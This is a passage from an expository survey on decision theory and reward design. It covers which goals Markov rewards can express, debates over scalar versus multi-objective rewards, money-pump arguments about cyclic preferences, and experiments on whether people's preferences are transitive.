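| Coffee | Coffee | No | a + c |
| Water | Water | No | b + d |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of the four rewards can rank the policies this way.

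The robot should serve coffee in the afternoon if it served water in the morning, and water if it served coffee. The morning's drink therefore reverses the preference about the afternoon's. Under the fifth axiom, the morning's drink can only multiply that preference by a factor between 0 and 1, which can weaken it, erase it or leave it unchanged, but can't reverse it.

Tasks with no suitable reward aren't rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that, given a task and an environment, either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

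The coffee task becomes easy if the robot's description of its situation includes what it served that morning, because the developer can then reward any afternoon drink that differs from the morning's. The text a language-model agent reads before each new step usually includes its earlier actions, and its reward can depend on the complete record. Requiring a Markov reward therefore restricts these agents much less than it seems to.

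### Goals that break the original axioms

Memory doesn't help when a goal violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that this happens when an agent must maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit.

Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible but may cause at most one scratch a day on average. Under plan A it makes 10 deliveries a day and causes one scratch, and under plan B it makes 20 and causes two. The developer prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot follows its plan or stays in the garage. Under plan A it now averages 5 deliveries and half a scratch a day, and under plan B it averages 10 deliveries and one scratch. B is now within the limit, so the developer prefers B, and this reversal violates independence.

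Absolute priorities, such as refusing to take any risk of death for ten dollars, violate continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) applies this idea to agents that must put safety before everything else. No finite penalty produces such a priority. If an accident costs a million points, the agent will accept an extra one-in-two-million chance of an accident to gain one point, since the expected loss is half a point.

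Shakerinava and colleagues show that preferences of this kind, if they satisfy the other axioms and are continuous among the safe outcomes, correspond to a reward with two parts. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer path, but chooses the path with the higher reward when two are equally dangerous. This is a total ordering that no single number represents, like the tired worker's ranking of drinks. Stefánsson's objection about trivial differences applies here too, since exact ties in the probability of an accident are probably rare outside such examples.

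### One reward or several?

The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express. Silver and colleagues made a different and bolder conjecture that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce intelligence. An agent given one point for every round pebble it collects might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may matter little for producing intelligence. They also say that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and they treat learning with several objectives as a special case whose solutions usually don't generalise.

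Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is the special case, because a list of rewards can contain just one, so any method that handles lists also handles single rewards. They also find the pebble collector alarming, because it reminds them of the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

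Their better argument, in my reading of the dispute's logic, concerns what a sum throws away.

A reward of 7 could be 5 for speed and 2 for safety, or the reverse, and an agent that receives only the 7 can't tell which. If its owner later decides that safety matters more, the agent has to learn again from new rewards. An agent that kept a separate estimate for each objective could switch to a different policy almost at once, and could report which trade-off led to a decision that went wrong. Separate scores don't ensure that the objectives are correct, because a developer can still forget to include safety.

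### What weighted sums miss

Vamplew and colleagues also object that an agent maximising a weighted sum can't choose some reasonable compromises. Suppose an agent has two goals, speed and care, and three available policies.

| Policy | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. Neither specialist dominates the balanced policy, because each scores 0 on a goal where the balanced policy scores 4. Many people would choose the balanced policy if a score of 0 means failing completely at something they care about.

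If speed has a weight of w and care a weight of 1 − w, the fast policy scores 10w, the careful one 10(1 − w), and the balanced one 4 whatever the weights are. The fast policy scores at least 5 when w is 1/2 or more, and the careful policy scores more than 5 when w is less than 1/2, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring policy will never find the balanced one by changing the weights. The balanced policy would have to average more than 5 across the two goals to win at equal weights.

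This matters in practice because weighted sums are common. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls them by far the most popular way to combine several objectives in problems of this type. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) identifies the same gap in language model training and responds by changing the weights during training. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces the fixed weighted sum with a ranking based on dominance for agents that use tools.

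The example depends on the agent having to pick one of the three policies. If it can toss a coin to choose between the fast and the careful policy, it averages 5 on both goals, which dominates the balanced policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes the general point that, when random mixtures are allowed, some mixture of the policies that weighted sums can find will match or beat any other policy on average.

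Whether an average is good enough depends on who is affected by the results. A delivery company that makes thousands of trips may be content if half are fast and half are careful. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the opposite case of a patient who must weigh a cure against side effects when choosing a treatment. The patient goes through the treatment only once, so the average over other patients doesn't help them.

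### A curved score is still one number

A defender of single rewards can accept all this and replace the weighted sum with another formula. Multiplying the two scores gives 0 for each specialist and 16 for the balanced policy. Taking the lower score gives 0 for each specialist and 4 for the balanced policy. Both formulas pick the balanced policy and still give the agent a single number to maximise, so the example shows a problem with weighted sums but not with using a single number.

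With a formula like this, the winning policy can depend on whether the developer averages before or after applying it. The coin toss between specialists has average scores of 5 and 5, and their product is 25, which beats the balanced policy's 16. But the patient needs the formula applied to each run, and then the coin toss scores 0 every time, so the balanced policy wins. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the two methods agree when the formula is a weighted sum and can recommend very different policies when it isn't.

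The new number in the defender's reply no longer builds up step by step. Suppose an agent can earn a point for speed or a point for care at each step, and its final score is the lower of the two totals. An agent with 3 points for speed and 1 for care should work on care, but if the totals are reversed it should work on speed, so the value of a point depends on the totals so far. Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward defined on the same states ranks all policies as a multi-objective goal does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards ranks them that way too. So no such reward can represent the lower-of-two-scores rule, except in degenerate cases, such as when one score is never higher than the other.

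Part of this drawback disappears for a language model that gets one reward per answer, because the developer can mark the complete answer on every criterion, then multiply the marks or take the lowest. Such formulas may still be harder to train on. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores several that could in theory reach policies like the balanced one, but reports failures in its experiments.

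Every formula of this kind ranks all three policies, including the fast one against the careful one. The product and the lower score both make those two tie. Dominance alone is a partial ordering and leaves all three unranked. A developer with no view on how much speed is worth how much care must still choose a trade-off before training can begin, because any such formula contains one.

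## What can happen to an agent whose preferences form a cycle?

An agent with a preference cycle can end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even when it knows every offer in advance. Philosophers who agree that this can happen can still disagree about whether it makes the agent's preferences irrational.

### Choosing from the whole cycle

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a job candidate whose preferences seem reasonable individually but form a cycle. A university offers to hire the candidate as a full professor at $5,000 a year, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate professor, and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige is worth more than $500. But the candidate prefers assistant to full professor, because the $1,000 difference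 outweighs the prestige.

An obvious rule is to choose an option only if you prefer no other option to it. The candidate cannot follow this rule here, because for each job there is another that the candidate prefers. Davidson and colleagues concluded that someone with these preferences cannot make a rational choice.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, is more lenient toward cyclic preferences. For Rabinowicz, preferring one job to another means judging it the better choice when only those two are available. That leaves open which to choose when there are three. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if some option is still worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if none is.

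*Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a rule that works for benign cycles. The rule rejects an option only if some alternative beats both that option and everything that option beats. The candidate may then choose any of the three jobs. But if the list also includes the full professorship with a $20 fee, the rule rejects that version, because the full professorship without the fee beats it and everything it beats. So a candidate with cyclic preferences may have no trouble choosing from the complete list, but trouble starts when the offers come in pairs.

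### The dean's three offers

In the *Money-Pump Arguments* version, the candidate already holds a contract for the full professorship. The dean knows the candidate's preferences and charges $20 for each change of contract.

| Offer | Candidate gives up | Candidate gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professorship | Assistant professorship | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant professorship | Associate professorship | $40 |
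| 3 | Associate professorship | Full professorship | $60 |

The candidate accepts each offer because they prefer the new contract to the old one plus $20. After three trades, they have the contract they started with and $60 less, and the dean can make the same offers again.

Davidson and colleagues told the story with payments of $25 and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Their version ends while the department head is still making the third offer, and it isn't clear that they meant to show someone paying for what he could have kept. They may have meant only that he would regret any choice he made.

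The dean needs only one payment to make the point. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020), the first two trades are free and the agent pays only for the last. The examples below follow that version.

### Looking ahead

The candidate in the story treats each offer as if it were the last. If the dean knows what is coming and the candidate doesn't, the loss may only show that the candidate was badly informed. In a fair test, the candidate has to know the dean's whole plan. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out that someone who sees where the trades lead can stop trading.

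Backward induction makes this precise. The candidate starts with the last offer, works out what they would do there, and uses that prediction to decide about the offer before it:

- **Third offer.** The candidate would hold the associate professorship, and would pay $20 to swap it for the full one.
- **Second offer.** Accepting would therefore lead to the full professorship minus $20, while refusing would leave the candidate with the assistant professorship. They prefer the assistant professorship, so they would refuse.
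- **First offer.** Accepting would therefore lead to the assistant professorship, and refusing would leave them with the full one. They accept.

The candidate makes one trade for free and stops with a contract they prefer to the original. Rabinowicz shows that this holds for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as a refusal ends the offers. An agent that correctly predicts where the first trade leads will make that trade only if it prefers the result to what it already has.

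This works only if the candidate predicts their own choices. They might instead consider all the possible results, decide that the associate professorship is good enough, and make the first two trades to get it. But when the third offer came, they would pay for the full professorship.

### A money pump that works on people who look ahead

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a way to exploit agents who use backward induction. The dean makes three offers, repeating any that the candidate refuses. The candidate will accept the last offer whatever it is and, by the same reasoning, the second. Their response to the first offer therefore determines whether they make three trades or two. They prefer the result of three trades, the full professorship minus $20, to the associate professorship they would get from two, so they make all three.

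This argument is weak because it treats refusing the first offer as a mistake, yet assumes that a candidate who made that mistake would choose perfectly afterwards and expect to do so. Someone who has just chosen irrationally might well do it again. If the candidate allows for that when predicting their later choices, refusing the first offer can be the better choice.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem with their Upfront Money Pump. The candidate again starts with the full professorship and knows all the offers in advance. This time, accepting any offer ends the negotiation.

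| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professorship minus $20 | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | Associate professorship | The dean makes offer 3 |
| 3 | Assistant professorship | Full professorship, free |

At the third offer, the candidate would take the assistant professorship, since they prefer it to the full professorship. At the second, they would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and would take the associate. So at the first, they are choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. They prefer the full professorship even with the fee, so they pay $20 to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

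The candidate pays because they look ahead. A short-sighted candidate would lose money in the standard pump but not in this one. They would refuse to pay $20 for a contract they already had, refuse the associate professorship because they prefer the full one, and accept the assistant professorship.

The argument also needs no assumptions about what people do after a mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer is rational. The candidate then reaches the second offer still rational and still trusting their own rationality. If refusing the second offer were rational too, they would go on to take the assistant professorship at the third. But they prefer the associate professorship, which they would get by accepting the second offer, so refusing it isn't rational and they would accept it. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the associate professorship, which they like less than the full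 professorship minus $20, so refusing the first offer isn't rational either.

Philosophers have been slow to recognise this point. *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (Gustafsson 2024) cites works from 2020 and 2022 that overlook it, and explains both pumps again in very short words.

### Larger sums, longer cycles and ties

The dean can make the loss as large as they like if a one-cent difference in price never changes the candidate's preferences. In another version by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, the dean first asks $1,000,000.02 for the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean asks $1,000,000.01 for the associate professorship, then $1,000,000.00 for the assistant one, and so on round the cycle, lowering the price by a cent each time, until the assistant professorship is offered for one cent. The candidate prefers each offer to the next,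 so they take the first. Few people on $5,000 a year could pay that much, but the argument works even if the candidate knowingly gives away only a cent for nothing.

Longer cycles work the same way. The dean first offers to let the agent keep its current option for a small fee, then offers the other options one at a time, in order of preference round the cycle.

The money pump argument needs an extra step to cover ties. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) objects that the classic pump works only against cycles of strict preference, so it can't support transitivity in general. For example, the sugar drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between neighbouring cups, so there is no strict cycle to exploit.

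A café could create a strict cycle by adjusting its prices. Suppose coffee with one lump of sugar is free, two lumps costs one cent and three costs two cents. The drinker now prefers one lump to two, and two to three, because each pair tastes the same and the cup with less sugar is cheaper. They still prefer three lumps to one if the better taste is worth more than two cents to them. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses this kind of step to turn any cycle that mixes ties with strict preferences into a strict one. The method relies on small differences to break ties, so it doesn't carry over to preferential gaps, which may remain despite small differences.

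### What the argument assumes

The Upfront Money Pump depends on several assumptions besides the cycle. One is that the candidate would pay some fee, however small, to swap a position for one they prefer, such as an associate professorship for a full one. Even if the candidate cares only about whole dollars and would not give up even one, the dean can charge them a small chance of losing a dollar. The dean will then collect only some of the time but still risk nothing.

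Another assumption is decision-tree separability, which means that how rational a choice is depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. At the third offer, for instance, the candidate should compare the assistant professorship with the full one and ignore the two offers they have refused. The forum post *A confusion about preference orderings* similarly notes the argument's assumption that past trades don't affect what the agent now prefers.

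The argument also assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free, and that the mere possibility of being exploited counts against the preferences that allow it. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the second assumption on the grounds that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on whether it happens to meet someone who would exploit it.

### Sticking to a plan

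The candidate could decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then refuse them. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice and thought it a better policy than backward induction. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* gives the everyday version, in which someone who knows a money pump is coming refuses the trade.

The difficulty is explaining why the candidate would refuse the third offer. It lets them swap the full professorship for one they prefer, and the dean has no more surprise offers to make. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses several possible explanations.

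The candidate might stick to the plan and refuse even though, all things considered, they want to accept. Gustafsson regards it as irrational to choose against the preference one has at the moment of choice. The plan served a purpose when the candidate made it, but now they would get what they want by breaking it.

Perhaps making the plan changed what the candidate wants, which is close to McClennen's own view as Rabinowicz describes it. But a candidate who escapes the money pump by changing their preferences has given up the cycle, as they should according to the money-pump argument.

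Or perhaps the plan makes the candidate unable to accept, as the ropes kept Odysseus from steering towards the Sirens. The candidate then had an extra option at the start, binding themselves to the plan, that wasn't among the dean's offers. Anyone who adds that option to the example can also set a price for it that makes it unattractive.

The candidate might also value sticking to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that the reasons for the plan no longer apply at the third offer, and that having made a decision is not in itself a reason to act on it. Many people would disagree, because they think less of someone who drops every plan as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

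Rabinowicz takes a middle position. A resolute person still has to decide at every step, so planning doesn't change the problem they face. But the ability to hold to a plan varies from person to person and tends to fade over longer periods. This ability is useful, but lacking it is not a failure of rationality. Rabinowicz concludes that being open to exploitation over time doesn't by itself show that someone is irrational.

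Suppose a married couple share their property. The wife would rather have Y than X, and X than Z, while her husband would rather have Z than Y. A trader can sell the wife Y for X, then sell the husband Z for Y, then sell the wife X for Z, and collect a fee each time. The couple have paid to get back what they had, but neither of them has cyclic preferences or has made an irrational trade. Rabinowicz thinks one person at different times can be much like this couple. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies to a similar comparison that the candidate wants the same things throughout, and so should find it easier to avoid a joint loss than two people with different wishes would.

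*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critique of Gustafsson's book, rejects separability altogether because agents do better in some decision problems if they give weight to branches they can no longer reach. The Upfront Money Pump is one such problem, since a candidate who refused all three offers would keep both the contract and the $20. Both sides can agree on which policy leaves the agent better off overall, but they disagree about whether that can make it rational to turn down something better at the last step.

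### Avoiding paths that may end badly

Self-regulation is a more modest rule than resolute choice. Where it can, an agent that follows this rule avoids any step that might lead, through permissible choices, to a result it would have rejected if choosing from the whole list. The candidate would not pick the full professorship with a fee from that list, so they refuse the dean's first offer. They then take the associate professorship at the second offer and pay nothing.

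The rule oddly requires the candidate to refuse the first offer, knowing that they will end up as an associate professor, although they would rather be a full professor and $20 poorer. The philosopher Arif Ahmed replies that the candidate still avoids exploitation. *Money-Pump Arguments* dismisses this as irrelevant, because the money-pump argument is about whether cyclic preferences are rational. But Ahmed's reply seems good if the worry is about losing money.

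Gustafsson describes a second money pump for people who follow this rule. Adapted to the dean example, it starts with a draw that gives the candidate one of the three contracts, each with probability 1/3. The dean will then offer a swap for $40.

| Contract drawn | Swap offered for $40 |
|---|---|
| Full professorship | Assistant professorship |
| Associate professorship | Full professorship |
| Assistant professorship | Associate professorship |

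If the candidate would still prefer to swap after a $40 charge, they will accept the swap whichever contract they draw. They will then have a 1/3 chance of each contract, as before, but be $40 poorer. Before the draw, the dean offers to cancel the swap for $20. The candidate can see that cancelling gives them the same chances for $20 instead of $40, so they pay.

The candidate could have had those chances without paying by refusing both offers. Self-regulation doesn't help, because it only forbids bad paths that the candidate can avoid. The candidate can foresee two results, losing $20 and losing $40, and would have rejected both at the start.

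### Describing the outcomes more finely

The candidate could also say that the dean's first offer is specifically a full professorship with a fee they needn't have paid, and that they would rather be an associate professor than accept that. They can then refuse the first offer and still have cyclic preferences between the three contracts.

Some fine-grained descriptions of outcomes are clearly legitimate. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and prefers Rome to mountaineering, but would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. Staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from just staying at home, so there is no cycle. Similarly, a mother with one treat and two children may not mind which child gets it but want to toss a coin. After the toss, she prefers to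 give the treat to the winner, because giving it to the other child would be unfair.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who pays $1 to move from one city to another, pays $1 to move back, and does this a thousand times. The person may want the journeys themselves. If so, an observer who sees a money pump has misread the person's preferences by assuming that only the final city matters.

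Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart allows such redescriptions only when they mark a difference that someone can rationally care about, and Gustafsson argues that merely having been pumped isn't such a difference. This is fairly convincing in the standard pump. By the third offer, the candidate has already lost the chance to keep the full professorship for free, and caring about that loss is like finishing a bad meal because it was expensive.

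In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate hasn't lost anything when the dean makes the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the candidate knows they won't keep the contract for free, so they should treat that chance as already gone. But they know this only because they predict that they will accept a later offer, and that prediction relies on separability. Someone who would stick to a plan of refusing has no reason to predict this. Gustafsson's defence therefore depends on whether the objection to resolute choice succeeds.

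### What if nobody makes the offers?

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may reasonably think offers like the dean's are unlikely. Derek Parfit adds that cyclic preferences could also have good effects. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts both points, because it claims only that the preferences don't fit together rationally, not that they will cost anyone money.

An agent may also be exploitable without being irrational. Rabinowicz accepts that agents with cyclic preferences are open to exploitation but doubts that this makes them irrational, and gives an example about beliefs. Suppose someone has good reason to expect that brainwashing will make them too sceptical about some claim. They are right to trust their present judgement over their future one, but a bookmaker can exploit the disagreement by selling them bets that lose money whatever happens. Rabinowicz admits that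 the comparison is imperfect, because an agent with a preference cycle doesn't expect its judgement to get worse.

An agent with cyclic preferences loses money only under certain conditions. In the Upfront Money Pump, the dean must know the candidate's preferences, make the offers in the right order and be believed when promising to stop after the first payment. The candidate must also be unable or unwilling to commit to refusing. *Money-Pump Arguments* cites a 2016 paper by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig for the finding that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously. Gustafsson thinks this doesn't undermine the argument, since people who change their preferences to stop the losses have learned its lesson. But the finding suggests that large losses are uncommon, which matters for predictions that competition will eliminate cyclic preferences in people, companies or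 AI agents.

An agent with cyclic preferences can lose out even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe an earlier example in which a generous dean lets the candidate swap the full professorship for the associate one, then the associate for the assistant one, then the assistant for the full one plus a $20 bonus. Any refusal ends the offers. The candidate would refuse the last swap, because they prefer the assistant professorship even to a full one with $20. Foreseeing this, they would refuse the second swap and keep the associate professorship, so they refuse the first swap too. They keep the full professorship but miss the $20 they would have gained by making all three swaps.

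Gustafsson doesn't count a missed bonus as a sign of irrationality, because even a person with perfectly ordered preferences may have to miss one. If they could keep trading for more money forever but would lose it all by never stopping, they would have to stop at some point and miss a larger sum. Still, missing a $20 bonus leaves the candidate $20 poorer than they could have been, just as paying $20 would.

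## Are people's preferences transitive, and is it a mistake when they are not?

Most people choose transitively most of the time, but experimenters have found that some people choose in cycles quite reliably when given certain options. It is harder to show that cyclic preferences cause these choices, and philosophers disagree about whether such preferences would be a mistake.

### Ignoring small differences

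The best-known experiment on the subject is by Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, who had students choose between pairs of these five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each prize as a number but each chance only as the black part of a disc, so the prizes were much easier to compare. Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. They would then choose a over b, b over c, and so on down the list. The difference between a and e is 4/24, which is hard to ignore, so the same people would choose e over a.

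Tversky first gave 18 Harvard students a short version of the task. Eight of them showed signs of the pattern and came back for five weekly sessions, in which they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in total. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

One participant chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose a over e only 3 times. Six of the eight participants had majority choices that formed a cycle, and Tversky counted five of these results as statistically significant. In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule of ignoring small differences almost exactly as Tversky had imagined it, but didn't think it would lead to intransitive choices.

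People can easily follow this rule outside the laboratory. Tversky describes a car buyer who plans to buy the basic model for $2,089. Power steering adds $78, which seems negligible next to the price of the car, as do $47 for a good radio and $64 for power brakes. After adding these and other extras, the buyer has a fully equipped car for $2,593 but would prefer the basic model, because the extras together aren't worth $504.

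In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which is a good reason to ignore small differences. Among the 15 students who passed a similar screening, 31% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the roughly 20% that a transitive model of their choices predicted. One student, shown the cycles, said there must have been a mistake. When Tversky explained the rule behind them, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

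Someone who scores each option separately always chooses transitively, but people often compare two options one attribute at a time and then add up the advantages on each side. Tversky proved more generally that, with at least three attributes, this method guarantees transitive choices only when every advantage counts in exact proportion to its size. The guarantee fails if people ignore small differences or give large ones extra weight.

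### Regret

Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, gives large differences extra weight. It assumes that people judge an option partly by what they would have got from the alternative. Suppose someone will draw one ball from a bag that contains a red, a white and a blue one, and can choose between bets with these prizes:

| Bet | Red | White | Blue |
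|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £10 | £20 |
| B | £10 | £20 | £0 |
| C | £20 | £0 | £10 |

A person who picks A over B will regret it mildly if the ball is red or white, since B would have paid £10 more. A person who picks B will regret it badly if the ball is blue, since A would have paid £20 more. If regret grows with the square of the difference, A's advantage counts for 20² = 400 and B's two advantages for 10² + 10² = 200, so the person prefers A. The same calculation favours B over C and C over A, so the preferences form a cycle. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent between all three bets, because each gives the same chances of £0, £10 and £20.

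Loomes and Sugden tested regret theory with Chris Starmer around 1990, using bets that depended on the same random draw. Participants produced the cycle that the theory predicts significantly more often than the reverse cycle. Careless mistakes would presumably produce both about equally often.

That inference fails if some choices are harder than others. The economists Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti pointed out in 1993 that transitive people who make more mistakes on one pair than on another can produce lopsided results. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and makes a mistake 5% of the time on the first two pairs but 30% of the time on the third. They will choose in the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with a probability of

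0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 ≈ 27%,

and in the reverse cycle less than 0.2% of the time. Starmer and Sugden also found that listing a prize in two columns instead of one can affect how people choose, and this effect can pass for intransitivity when bets in the same experiment differ in layout.

### Changing preferences can look cyclic

A person's most frequent choices can form a cycle even if the person makes no mistakes and never has cyclic preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places. In each pairing, the adviser chooses one place two-thirds of the time: the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre.

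The adviser simply prefers the nearest place, and teaches in a different building on each of three days:

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

The adviser's preferences are transitive on each day, and the cycle appears only when Jim adds up the choices from different days. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a participant chose it more than half the time, so his test couldn't distinguish someone like the adviser from someone whose preferences are cyclic.

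Preferences that are transitive at every moment can still produce only some combinations of choices. If P(A over B) is the probability of choosing A from A and B, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for any three options. This is the triangle inequality. For Jim's adviser, with the alumni centre as A, the library as B and the coffee shop as C, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1.

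Another student's adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The left side is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though these choices look more orderly than those of Jim's adviser. This adviser prefers B to A on at most 10% of days and C to B on at most 10%, which leaves at least 80% of days when they prefer A to B and B to C. If their preferences were transitive, they would therefore choose A over C at least 80% of the time, not 70%.

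Tversky's first participant violates the inequality too. For gambles a, c and e, the left side is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices for each pair, a person with transitive preferences could get such a result by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that if a person's true choice probabilities only just satisfied the inequality, departures at least as large as this participant's would happen about a third of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight participants violated the inequality significantly.

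They then reanalysed 107 data sets from other experiments, including those of Loomes, Starmer and Sugden. Twelve violated the inequality, four of them significantly, which is about as many significant violations as chance would produce. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students and no screening, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student made 818 choices. One student violated the inequality significantly for both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did for the other prizes.

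All these experiments forced participants to choose. As Regenwetter and colleagues point out, a forced choice hides ties and preferential gaps, because a participant who can't rank two gambles still has to pick one. Someone with gaps may therefore violate the inequality without having a preference cycle.

### What the triangle inequality misses

A person can also satisfy the inequality when all their preferences are cyclic, as Birnbaum (2011) shows in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. Suppose a participant goes through 100 rounds, choosing once between A and B, once between B and C, and once between A and C in every round. In 66 rounds the participant chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 makes the opposite choices. Every round contains a cycle, but the inequality still holds, because its left side is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98.

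Birnbaum therefore recommends looking at the complete set of answers in each round. To separate real cycles from mistakes, the experimenter asks every question twice in the same round and assumes that the participant's real preferences don't change during the round. If e is the chance of a mistake, the two answers to a question will disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if they disagree 18% of the time, e is 10%. The experimenter can then estimate how many of the observed cycles are real.

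The two methods differ in what they assume changes between questions. Regenwetter and colleagues treat each answer as an independent draw from the participant's varying preferences. But Birnbaum found in their data that, for 15 of the 18 students, answers from rounds close together resembled each other more than answers from rounds far apart, which shouldn't happen if the answers are independent. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), a group that includes Regenwetter, objected that the tests Birnbaum later developed have unknown error rates and give results that don't replicate within the same participant.

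Neither side found much sign of the cycles Tversky reported. Birnbaum cites a study in which 327 people chose between similar gambles with prizes a hundred times larger. An estimated 1% of them had a real preference cycle over the three gambles analysed. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues also report in *Risky decision making* (2016) that later experiments didn't reproduce the behaviour and that few people fit the predicted pattern.

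Tversky's explanation has also done badly as a general account of how people gamble. Birnbaum (2010) found that few individuals chose in line with any version of the rule. One revealing test uses these two pairs:

| Gamble | Better prize | Chance of better prize | Otherwise | Share preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, first pair | $4.25 | 5% | $3.25 | 95% |
| Risky, first pair | $7.25 | 5% | $1.25 | 5% |
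| Safe, second pair | $4.25 | 95% | $3.25 | 7% |
| Risky, second pair | $7.25 | 95% | $1.25 | 93% |

In each pair, both gambles offer the same chance of the better prize, so people who compare one attribute at a time should ignore that chance and make the same choice in both pairs. Nearly everyone switches, presumably because they combine the chances with the prizes. Birnbaum suspects that Tversky's cycles may have been real for a few people but came from the discs, whose black areas showed the chances. If two slightly different areas look identical, a participant will treat the chances as equal without having any rule about small differences.

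### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Stronger evidence comes from lotteries that Butler and Pogrebna (2018) based on a puzzle about which of two options is more likely to win. Their paper, *Predictably intransitive preferences*, illustrates the puzzle with a fund manager who will reward a broker for picking the portfolio that does best. Portfolio A returns $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Portfolio B returns $3 million for certain. Portfolio C returns $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

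A beats B with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 2/3. But C beats A whenever C returns $5 million, and also when C returns $2 million and A returns $1 million, so it beats A with probability

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

A broker who wants the reward should therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

Butler and Pogrebna adapted the puzzle into 11 sets of three lotteries and asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose between every pair twice. One set was:

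| Lottery | Prizes, each with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

In the first round, 59 of the 100 students chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Transitive preferences that change at random before every choice can produce cycles at most 8/27 (about 30%) of the time. In the other ten sets, between 8% and 35% of students made cyclic choices in the first round.

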